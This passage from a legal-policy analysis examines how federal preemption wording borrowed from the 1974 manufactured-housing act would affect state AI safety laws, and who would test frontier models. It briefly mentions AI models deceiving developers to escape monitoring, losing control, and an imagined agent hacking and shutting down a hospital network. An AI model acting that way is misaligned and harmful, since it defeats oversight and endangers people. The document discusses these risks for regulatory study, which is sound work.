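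Most AI devices have taken the quicker route, so their manufacturers get less protection from lawsuits. It is unclear how *Riegel*'s reasoning would apply to fully approved software that later changed under a plan. The manufacturer could argue that the FDA had approved the plan and therefore every change made under it. An injured patient could reply that the agency had never examined the version that caused the harm. An AI developer would face the same objection if it argued that federal approval blocked lawsuits over a frequently updated model.

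Congress has also considered dividing authority over medical AI between the FDA and the states. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs only if the FDA had cleared or approved it and the state had authorized it to prescribe.

### Uses that nobody listed

The housing act covers only structures "designed to be used as a dwelling", so it did not need a list of uses. It defines a defect partly as something that makes a home unfit for its ordinary intended use. A general-purpose model has no comparable ordinary use, since one customer may use it to write software and another to answer patients' questions. The developer cannot test it for every use in advance, and the deployer, who knows the use, may know little about how the model works.

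A law can try to avoid this problem by regulating harms instead of uses. SB 53 focuses on catastrophes, so it can miss less extreme harms. Pho (2026) reported in September, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that the law did not cover an early hacking case involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the law's author, called that a mistake. GovAI also notes that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission, risks that lawmakers treated as hypothetical not long ago.

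Defining AI very broadly creates a different problem. The 2025 moratorium's definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people set. Lenhart argued that most digital products now come close to meeting it. A safety standard with that scope would apply to both spam filters and frontier models, so its rules would have to be very general to make sense for each.

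Congress could also let existing agencies regulate the uses they know. The FDA would handle diagnosis and transportation regulators would handle driving, each with its own tests. This is probably the most reliable way to write performance standards, but it leaves gaps where no agency has clear authority. For example, California's legislature acted on companion chatbots before any federal law dealt with them specifically. The housing act lets states fill such gaps.

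### When the vehicle is also the driver

Federal law has divided authority over cars since 1966. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles, while states license drivers, write traffic rules and require insurance. The federal vehicle safety law's preemption clause is almost the same as the housing act's. The division was fairly clear while a person did the driving. In an automated car, the vehicle does the driving, so the federal government and the states can both plausibly claim authority to regulate it.

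The federal standards assumed a human driver and required equipment that a driverless car does not need. NHTSA has been removing these design rules. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. The agency's head said in July that it would "absolutely" consider doing the same for steering wheels, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026). Until the rules change, a company whose car does not comply needs a temporary exemption. Amazon's Zoox got one in summer 2026. NHTSA is investigating Tesla's Cybercab taxis in Austin because Tesla did not go through the exemption process, according to the technology blog Techdirt.

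Deciding whether an automated car drives well is harder than removing its pedals. In July the Department of Transportation urged developers to keep their cars from getting in the way of police, fire trucks and ambulances. It warned that a car which "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public", according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. State traffic law has always governed yielding to an ambulance, but whether an automated car yields also depends on software that the manufacturer wrote and can update.

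The administration now wants federal rules for this behavior too. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) described early work on them in July. On September 3 the US Department of Transportation published a national strategy that promises "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" (*Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*). The department also aims to move the vehicles, including commercial trucks, from limited deployments toward broader use (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*).

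NHTSA's planned method resembles a performance standard for AI. According to the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda, the agency would identify the skills a self-driving car must have and test them in ways that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". It would also define where and under what conditions the system may drive, and track safety outcomes for each skill. In the agenda, the agency acknowledges that "there is no uniform approach" to assessing these vehicles and objects to the patchwork of state laws. It has scheduled only a preliminary request for comments, for October 2026, so binding tests are probably years away.

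A driverless car should be easier to test than a general-purpose model, because driving is one activity, most failures are visible, and cars on the road produce a steady record of crashes per mile. Regulators still have no agreed test for driverless cars, even though companies have carried paying passengers in them for several years. A standard for frontier models would have to test many more skills, with far less evidence about which scores predict harm.

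States have meanwhile written their own rules. In *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, Chenoweth (2026) reported in August that driverless trucks were meeting public wariness and lawsuits as they moved from testing to deployment. The trucking industry wants more consistency, and the American Trucking Associations supports a pending bill, the Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act, meant to keep vehicle safety rules the same in every state (Guthrie, 2026, *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations*).

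In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from regulating the "design, construction, or performance" of automated driving systems unless their rules were identical to federal standards. States would have kept control of licensing, registration, insurance and traffic laws. Unlike the housing act's ban, this one would have applied even where NHTSA had no standard in force. The Senate never passed a companion bill. Representative Bob Latta proposed a new version in 2026 that relies on a "safety case", in which a manufacturer argues from evidence that its system is safe enough for the places where it will drive. Each company can choose its own tests for a safety case, but it must defend a conclusion about the finished product, which SB 53 does not require in a safety framework.

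## What would happen to state AI laws if Congress reused the 1974 wording?

If Congress attached the 1974 wording to a federal law on safety frameworks and incident reports, that law would probably override California's and New York's reporting deadlines, at least for large developers. Colorado's law on consequential decisions would survive. The outcome is uncertain for Illinois's annual audit, and also for negligence suits unless Congress copied the housing act's savings clause too. No court has applied wording like this to an AI law, so these predictions are inferences from the text and from cases about homes, cars and medical devices.

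### An imagined federal law

Suppose Congress requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The deadline and the definition of an incident both come from the June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Incidents include any unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), any failure of the model's safety measures and any loss of control over the model.

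The imagined law then copies the original sentence of section 5403(d), with "AI model" in place of "manufactured home". A state would lose any standard on the construction or safety of a covered model if a federal standard in effect dealt with the same aspect of performance and the two were not identical. The law omits the rest of the housing act, including the savings clause for lawsuits and the provision that preserves state authority where HUD has no standard.

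Applying the 1974 clause to AI models instead of homes causes a problem. The strength of a roof is an aspect of a home's performance, but publishing a plan or filing a report is something a company does. Read literally, the clause might override no state laws, because neither the federal duties nor the state ones concern how a model performs. A court would probably avoid a reading that left Congress's words without any effect. It would more likely ask whether the federal and state rules deal with the same subject, and the results below assume that it would.

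### Five state measures under the clause

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, as the federal rule does, but the two rules define incidents differently. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, unauthorized access to a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. California also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and it requires developers to report to its own Office of Emergency Services. In the Wisconsin formaldehyde case, different wording was enough to invalidate the state's warning label. California's rule would probably be overridden for the same reason, unless Congress copied the state's definitions or California adopted the federal ones.

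California requires incident reports from every frontier developer, including those with less than $500 million in revenue. It could keep requiring them from smaller developers, because the imagined federal law applies only to large ones and a smaller company's model would not be "covered". Modular homes stay under state codes for a similar reason. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause has no such limit.

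New York's rule is easier to judge. *Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) sets the deadline at 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Federal law would override this rule for large developers because it covers the same subject as the federal rule and is not identical. A company could comply with both by reporting to each government within 72 hours, but under a ceiling that makes no difference. If Congress had chosen 72 hours instead of 15 days, New York would have had the better chance of keeping its rule.

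New York could at least enforce its rule until the federal standard took effect. Under the U.S. Code, a new HUD standard normally takes effect between 180 days and one year after HUD issues it. If an AI standard followed a similar schedule, New York could collect reports during that period.

Both states also require developers to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The June draft has a similar rule. If the imagined law left it out, the states could argue that emergency warnings are a separate subject. A developer would answer that Congress had set one deadline for all serious incidents, and the Wisconsin court's broad approach favors the developer. Congress could therefore unintentionally override the states' emergency warning rules by omitting its own.

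Illinois's audit is a harder case because the imagined federal law has no rule about audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks a developer's compliance with the state's act. Illinois could argue that the federal standard does not override its audits because Congress did not address them.

A developer would reply that the auditor would have little left to examine. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version from before the governor signed it, has the auditor check compliance with the section that requires a safety framework. Federal law would now govern frameworks, so that section would be preempted unless it was identical to the federal rule. Illinois could rewrite the act so that auditors checked the federal framework instead. That would look like a second enforcement system, which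 HUD's regulations forbid for manufactured homes, but the preemption clause itself mentions only standards. The developer has a slightly better argument against the audit as written, but Illinois would have the better argument if it rewrote the act.

Colorado's replacement law should survive. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated technology used "to materially influence a consequential decision", such as one about a job or a place at a school. Some of that technology will be simple scoring software that contains no covered model. Even if a landlord's screening tool runs on a frontier model, a notice to the rejected tenant has little to do with the model's construction or safety, and a federal standard on catastrophic risk does not deal with tenant screening. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes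 that the law also requires documentation. A developer might try to compare that duty with the federal duty to publish a framework, but the documents would serve different purposes. xAI's pending lawsuit is a greater threat to the law.

The negligence suit could arise if an AI agent broke into a hospital's network without human direction and shut it down, and the hospital sued the developer for releasing the model without enough testing. In the Oklahoma smoke-detector case, the Tenth Circuit relied on the housing act's savings clause when it decided that a common-law duty did not count as a state "standard". The imagined law has no such clause for the hospital to rely on, but the hospital could still argue that publishing a framework and testing a model carefully are different subjects.

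If Congress added the savings clause, the hospital would probably win this point but could face a second defense. Honda escaped liability in *Geier* because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices. A developer could argue that Congress had likewise let each company choose its own safety methods. That argument would be weak unless Congress or an agency had explained why it wanted a variety of methods. Congress could also rule it out by borrowing the sentence in SB 53 that makes the act's duties "cumulative" with those under other laws.

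| State measure | Condition that decides the result | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| California's 15-day incident report | Identical to the federal standard | Falls for large developers, survives for smaller ones |
| New York's 72-hour incident report | Identical to the federal standard | Falls for large developers, survives for smaller ones |
| Illinois's annual audit | Same aspect of performance | Arguable, with developers slightly ahead |
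| Colorado's law on consequential decisions | Construction or safety; same aspect of performance | Survives |
| Negligence suit | Whether a "standard" includes a common-law duty; same aspect of performance | Arguable, but probably survives if Congress adds a savings clause |

### What is the "same aspect of performance" for a general-purpose model?

None of the five measures regulates what a model itself may do, and a rule that did would be the hardest test of the clause. Suppose a state required every frontier model to refuse at least 99 out of 100 standard requests for help with a cyberattack. The federal law requires only a framework that explains how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks. If the relevant aspect of performance is "safety", "catastrophic risk" or "cyberattacks", the federal law already covers it and overrides the state rule. The state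 rule would stand if the aspect is how often a model refuses dangerous requests, because the federal law has no standard on that.

Homes raise the same problem, as the Wisconsin formaldehyde dispute showed, but a house's separate parts limit it somewhat. A standard for wiring clearly doesn't cover the strength of the roof. In a general-purpose model, by contrast, one set of weights produces everything from poems to computer code, and a change meant to stop one kind of harm can affect many other answers. A developer could therefore plausibly describe almost any state safety rule as part of the general subject of managing the model's risks.

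The Supreme Court faced a similar conflict between general federal duties and specific state claims in its two medical-device cases. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) arose after Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The lawsuit alleged that Medtronic had designed and manufactured the device negligently and had not given adequate warnings. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through a quicker review that averaged about 20 hours, compared with about 1,200 for full approval.

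All nine justices let the design claim proceed, because that clearance had not imposed a federal requirement on the pacemaker's design. The Court split five to four on the claims about manufacturing and warnings. Federal rules covered both subjects, but they applied to medical devices in general, and the majority held that such rules did not override Florida's ordinary duties of care. It relied partly on an FDA regulation under which federal law overrides a state requirement only if the agency has set specific requirements for a particular device.

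In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court reached the opposite result. A doctor treating Charles Riegel's blocked artery inflated a balloon catheter beyond the pressure limit on its label. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. The Court held, eight to one, that the FDA's full approval had imposed specific federal requirements on the catheter and that these displaced Riegel's claims under New York law. The claims were displaced even though New York's duties of care applied to all products, not just medical devices. A patient could still sue if the manufacturer had broken the federal requirements.

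A duty to publish a safety framework looks much more like the generic rules in the pacemaker case, because it applies to every large developer and no official decides how often a particular model may help with a cyberattack. On that reasoning, the state's 99-out-of-100 rule and the hospital's negligence suit would both survive, even without a savings clause. If a federal agency instead approved each model and barred the developer from changing it without permission, the situation would be more like the catheter case, and federal law might override both the rule and the suit.

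Developers would have several answers. The pacemaker decision relied in part on the presumption against preemption, which the Court no longer applies to express clauses, and on an FDA regulation that has no counterpart in AI law. The Wisconsin court also read the housing clause broadly. And a developer could argue that Congress, by adopting a flexible rule, deliberately let companies set their own limits, and that a state test would take that choice away.

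The state still has the better argument under the original 1974 sentence. HUD's formaldehyde limits displaced Wisconsin's, but the imagined law sets no limit on dangerous answers from a model. If a general duty to manage risk displaced every specific rule about risk, Congress could remove a state's safety limit even though no one in the federal government had considered what the limit should be. But this is a prediction about a close case, and a developer and a state could spend years in court before getting an answer.

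Congress could avoid some of this litigation by stating which state laws it means to displace. Bullock argues that the scope of preemption should match the scope of the federal policy. For example, a federal law on whistleblowers and transparency could displace the whistleblower protections in section 4 of SB 53 and the transparency rules in section 2. The 1974 wording is also meant to match preemption to federal policy, but it leaves courts to decide the scope case by case.

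A federal law that lists the kinds of state law it displaces can also be worded too broadly. The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a federal transparency law that would displace state laws in four categories: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and "mental health". Bullock likes the approach but thinks "mental health" is too broad, because Ball probably meant only laws on AI therapy. Noticing and fixing such a mistake before a bill passes is easier than interpreting a vague phrase afterward.

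### The same measures under other wording

The next table keeps the federal duties and the five state measures the same and changes only the preemption language. It includes any exceptions a proposal made for general laws or lawsuits. For California and New York, it gives the result for large developers.

| Wording | California's report | New York's report | Illinois's audit | Colorado's law | Negligence suit |
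|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1974 sentence | Falls | Falls | Arguable | Survives | Arguable |
| 1974 sentence, "broadly and liberally construed" | Falls | Falls | Probably falls | Probably survives | Arguable, at more risk |
| June 2026 draft | Arguable | Arguable | Probably falls | Survives | Survives |
| 2025 moratorium | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Probably survives |
| White House's "undue burdens" | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable, at more risk | Arguable | Depends on who caused the harm |
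| Federal floor | Probably survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

In 2000, Congress added an instruction to the housing act that protects the "comprehensiveness" of HUD's standards as well as their uniformity. In an AI law, the same instruction would hurt Illinois most, because a developer could argue that the state's compulsory audit competes with federal supervision. Illinois would answer, as cities have on zoning, that the instruction does not extend the preemption clause to new subjects. It would also be odd to protect the comprehensiveness of a federal AI standard that consisted of two duties, when HUD's code covers most parts of a house.

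The instruction could also make the hospital's suit easier to block. It refers to state "requirements or standards", and since the catheter case courts have normally read "requirements" to include common-law duties. The housing act's savings clause largely prevents this problem for homes. An AI law without such a clause would give a developer a stronger argument for blocking the suit than the original sentence would.

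#### "Targeting" or "regulating" development

Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* described the June draft as barring state laws "targeting the development of AI models". The draft uses a form of "targeting" only in its findings. Its operative clause bars any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The difference could matter in court because "targeting" suggests a test of the legislature's purpose, while "regulating" suggests a test of what the law does.

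The draft defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. It does not override state laws on activities "upon or after" deployment. Illinois's audit would probably be overridden, at least in large part, because it examines how a company assesses a model and decides whether to release it. Colorado's law would remain in force because it concerns the use of a finished system. IAPP's *A view from DC* also describes the draft as leaving room for state laws on use and deployment. The negligence suit could still proceed because the draft expressly preserves common-law remedies.

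State incident-reporting rules can cover events both during development and after deployment. If thieves steal the weights of an unreleased model, the incident happens during development, and federal law would probably override a state requirement to report it. If a released model escapes its operator's control, the incident happens after deployment, and the same requirement might survive. The sponsors apparently meant to override all three frontier laws, but the exception for later activities gives states a reasonable argument that they can still require reports of incidents after deployment. Just Security, a law and policy journal, had already warned about the boundary between development and deployment in its criticism of the White House framework. It asked how a court would classify a law that requires a bias audit of training data before release, and noted that some AI agents can retrain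 themselves while in use.

A supporter quoted in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* praised the draft for creating a "clear national standard for how AI models are developed". That fairly describes the draft's aim, but like the later FRONTIER Act, it would have barred state laws as much as a year before it required large developers to publish their federal frameworks.

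#### "Regulating" AI

The 2025 moratorium would have been the simplest to apply. California, New York and Illinois regulate AI models, and Colorado regulates automated decisions, so it would have blocked all four measures. Courts would not have needed to decide whether a state law covered the same aspect of performance as a federal rule, because the moratorium did not depend on any federal rule.

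The negligence suit would probably survive under the exception for generally applicable laws. The hospital could also rely on *Sprietsma*, a boat-propeller case in which the Supreme Court read "a law or regulation" to mean statutes and regulations, not the common law. The moratorium used similar wording. A state therefore could no longer require incident reports or audits in advance, but its courts could still award damages after an accident.

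#### "Undue burdens"

In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". That phrase alone does not make clear whether any one of the four statutes and regulations would be overridden. A judge might consider a 15-day report a trivial burden and an annual audit a substantial one. Colorado's law affects many more businesses, so a judge would have to decide whether to count the burden on each business or on all of them together.

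Just Security's main objection is that "undue burden" has no settled meaning in preemption law. The phrase comes from cases about state laws that interfere with interstate commerce, such as *Pike*, which involved Arizona cantaloupes. The framework instead addresses burdens on AI development and use. A state rule might slow the adoption of AI without seriously harming interstate trade.

The White House's version also leaves out the benefits to the state, which courts weigh under *Pike*. A judge who took it literally could strike down an expensive rule that prevented many deaths and keep a cheap one that did nothing. Just Security accepts that Congress may adopt such a test. Congress could fix part of the problem by telling courts to consider safety benefits, but judges would then have to weigh money against other values, a task that divided the Supreme Court in the California pork case.

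The phrase does have one advantage over the 1974 clause, because a burden test could leave harmless differences alone, such as a separate form for a state agency. The housing act overrides a differing state rule on the same aspect of performance even if obeying it would cost almost nothing. But under a burden test, companies would need evidence of cost for each law they challenged, and a ruling on California's law might be little help in judging New York's. A case-by-case test is therefore a poor way to provide the predictability that supporters of one national rule want.

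Other parts of the framework would make Colorado's law and the negligence suit more vulnerable. It also opposes state burdens on using AI for anything that would be lawful without it. Choosing tenants or job applicants is lawful without AI, so a landlord could challenge Colorado's rules on that ground. Just Security objects that the same activity can become more dangerous when software performs it. Competitors may each lawfully set their own prices, but a shared pricing algorithm can help them coordinate faster than antitrust law was designed to handle.

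The framework would keep generally applicable state laws but stop states from penalizing developers for a "third party's unlawful conduct" involving their models. The hospital's suit might survive if the AI agent acted on its own and fail if a criminal directed it. Developers could also fight the suit on other grounds. Just Security reports that, in cases about suicides linked to chatbots, developers have argued that a chatbot is a service rather than a product and that they owe no duty of care to users who seek therapy.

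#### A federal floor

Congress could turn the 1974 clause into a floor by replacing "not identical to" with "less protective than". New York's report and Illinois's audit would survive because they add to the federal duties. So would Colorado's law and the negligence suit. California's report is a little less certain to survive. It has the same 15-day deadline as the imagined federal rule but covers fewer thefts of model weights, so a developer could call it less protective. Illinois's engrossed bill is similarly mixed, because it sets a stricter deadline of 72 hours but leaves out thefts that injure nobody.

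California and New York already have a way to reduce the duplicate paperwork. Each may designate a federal reporting rule that is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state's. New York would still require copies of the reports. Its own deadline is 72 hours, so it could accept a federal deadline of 72 hours or less, but probably not one of 15 days. Illinois's engrossed bill is harder to satisfy because the federal law must also require equivalent independent audits.

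A floor also would not expose developers to a different rule in every city. SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted on or after January 1, 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois's engrossed bill goes further and reserves regulation of frontier models to the state.

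## Who would write and check a national AI standard?

In December 2026 no public body in the United States was equipped to write and check a binding AI standard. The most likely candidate, CAISI, had $10 million a year and no power to stop a release. Private evaluators had agreements to work inside two leading developers, on terms they had negotiated with the companies.

A standard that overrides state law needs somebody to draft it, test products, inspect the companies, punish violations and revise the text.

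| Task | Manufactured homes | AI in December 2026 | AI under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A committee proposes and HUD decides | States set duties; developers write their own safety frameworks | Congress sets duties; developers write their own safety frameworks |
| Testing | Manufacturers, with design agencies checking the results | Developers, with CAISI and outside evaluators by invitation | Developers, with a licensed organization assessing the largest ones |
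| Inspecting | Production agencies in the factory | Evaluators a developer lets in; auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Annual auditors, plus the licensed organization |
| Penalizing | HUD | States with frontier laws | Federal officials and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Revising | HUD, usually after the committee proposes | State legislatures | Commerce may raise the thresholds; other changes to the act need Congress |

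### What CAISI can do

CAISI belongs to NIST, the standards institute inside the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and has no statute of its own. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it the industry's main contact for testing, and NIST counts seventeen more assignments from the administration's AI Action Plan. A later secretary could probably reassign that work without asking Congress. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported that the president ordered the executive branch to use the term "Super Intelligence". CAISI was then renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

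CAISI depends on developers' cooperation because it cannot make them submit a model or act on the results. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers, help with voluntary industry standards, and evaluations focused on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what a model could do if misused. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which a state agency would struggle to match.

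The center is also short of money and leadership. Its budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A director hired in April lost the job within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. The center has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials said that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others expect the connection to bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Political influence would do more damage under a federal ceiling, because a state that distrusted the center's findings could not impose stricter rules.

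In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Representative Obernolte, who wrote the bill, called that sum "insufficient" and offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. He withdrew both, conceding that nobody yet knew the right numbers. Even if the bill passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money. In early December the science agencies' 2027 budgets remained unsettled, with temporary funding due to expire on December 11, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

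The FRONTIER Act would give the government much harder jobs, including licensing assessors and deciding when a model is dangerous enough to suspend. The Senate negotiators also considered letting it block a model before release. Suspending or blocking a frontier model would require people who can judge it quickly and defend that judgment in court. Even $100 million a year might not be enough to hire many of them, since the developers are hiring from the same small group.

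### Evaluators inside the companies

Private groups have meanwhile started working in the developers' offices. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behavior in AI, argues that testing a finished model comes too late because a model can do harm while the company is still using it internally, and that much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and controls. Housing inspectors similarly visit the factory to see inside the walls before workers close them.

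Anthropic has given METR the widest access. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (Sizov, 2026). METR publishes its own conclusions, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require METR to remove material in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models, but METR may then comment on whether the redactions were justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine.

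METR also took no payment for its October assessment of Anthropic, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews. The assessment shows that an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill can still disagree with it in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR could not make Anthropic act on that opinion.

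OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering four groups, METR among them. The terms are tighter.

| | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks, from early December |
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior |
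| Limits on publishing | OpenAI may ask for confidential material to come out, but not because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may ask for non-public material to come out; no results on models used only inside the company |
| Right to describe those limits | Yes | Yes |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, sets out its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the visiting staff. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo also can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the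 agreements but thought they fell short of Sam Altman's promise in September to give evaluators employee-level access. By December 4, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach an answer, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

The harshest critic of these arrangements, the blogger SE Gyges, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has authority only as long as Anthropic allows, and is too close to Anthropic socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's November reports, published after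 the essay, weaken the suggestion that METR cannot criticize Anthropic, but its authority still depends on Anthropic's consent. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators also face political attacks over their links to effective altruism, a charitable movement that has long worried about AI catastrophes.

The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors would address part of this, because a very large developer could no longer end outside scrutiny when the findings became awkward. The government could also make conflict-of-interest rules a condition of the license. But Ajeya Cotra, a writer on AI risk, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Even a licensed assessor with full legal access would therefore have to rely heavily on judgment, and two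 assessors could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Inspectors paid by the firms they inspect

Home manufacturers pay their inspectors and usually choose them. METR and Transluce have declined AI developers' money, which makes them financially more independent than the housing inspectors. They can do this because they have other funding. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, about seven times what CAISI gets in a year. But voluntary funding is an unreliable way to support a legal requirement, since every covered developer would need an assessor even if donors lost interest.

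Alternatively, Congress could charge frontier developers a fee, as HUD charges manufacturers, and have the government assign and pay the assessors. Developers then could not pick a lenient assessor, the way manufacturers still can under HUD's system. HUD's bans on inspectors owning a manufacturer's stock would also be easy to apply to AI assessors.

Two of HUD's other safeguards would be harder to copy. Housing inspectors compare each home with an approved design and can withhold its label, but AI has neither a detailed design code nor a label. HUD can also disqualify a bad agency because others can do the same work. Few groups can assess a frontier model, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so disqualifying one assessor could leave several developers without a replacement.

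### States as enforcers of a federal rule

States can enforce HUD's code but cannot change it, and the FRONTIER Act would offer state attorneys general a similar role. Congress used the same compromise for national nutrition labels, when state officials feared weak rules and distant enforcement. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, legislators responded with tough rules that states could enforce, and the first Bush administration then dropped its doubts about a uniform law.

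The legal side of this work should carry over well to AI. Attorneys general already investigate companies, take complaints and sue. They can check whether a developer filed a report on time without knowing how to train a model. States could also keep enforcing the standard if the federal agency lost interest, since fifty elected or appointed officials are unlikely to all lose interest at once.

Technical inspection would not carry over from housing to AI. States had building officials and inspection programs before HUD existed, and factories were spread around the country, but no state has a comparable corps of AI inspectors. A uniform standard may also be enforced less consistently in AI than in housing. Inspectors who measure the same ceiling should get the same height, but attorneys general may disagree about whether a company followed its safety framework. Congress could reduce that risk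 by letting a federal agency issue binding interpretations, or by requiring states to notify the agency before they sue.

### A committee with balanced seats

HUD's consensus committee splits its twenty-one seats equally among the industry, consumers, and a third group of officials and others. That split doesn't depend on the product, so a committee for AI could use it too. Such a committee would make it harder for developers to write a national standard in private.

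Filling the seats would be harder. Seven industry members could include most of the developers a frontier AI standard covers, whereas in housing they are a small sample of the firms that make and sell homes. Many independent AI experts have worked for those developers or are close to people who do. The members would also need evidence that companies keep secret. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and a committee of competitors probably couldn't be shown it either.

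Speed is the greater problem. HUD's committee has sometimes gone eight years between published sets of revisions. NIST already lags behind the technology, even when its guidance is voluntary. Its draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to what a person could do unaided is open for public comment until February 22, 2027. It would be sensible for an AI committee to revise the standard's duties every few years and for technical staff to replace individual tests whenever they stop working.

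### One regulator or fifty?

Opponents of a single federal regulator fear delay. If every new model needed approval, a small agency would have a queue, and an update that fixed a dangerous flaw might have to wait in it. CAISI had done only about 40 evaluations in its whole existence up to May 2026. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem because it does not require approval before release. A power to block releases, like the one discussed in the Senate talks, would depend much more on the agency's size.

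Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is harder to prevent by design. Large developers have the best experts and most of the evidence, and can more easily afford to comply with rules that would burden a smaller rival. CAISI's mission adds to the danger. NIST describes CAISI as the industry's primary point of contact and also tells it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Congress once gave a single commission similarly mixed duties, to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and later created a separate safety regulator after a series of accidents.

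Supporters of a national standard reply that fifty regulators would be worse because none would have enough expertise. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue more generally that highly technical fields benefit from having scientists concentrated in one place, and cite the thousands of scientists at the FDA. Fifty AI agencies paying state salaries would compete for a few hundred capable people, and a large developer could probably outargue most of the agencies.

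That reply is a strong argument against states testing models, but the existing frontier laws require little state testing. California can punish a company for breaking its own published plan, and Illinois will rely on private auditors. The need for expertise is also a better argument for federal testing than for a federal ceiling. CAISI could test each model once and give the results to every state, which could then decide what to require. The center would need enough money to run the tests and would have to start publishing again.
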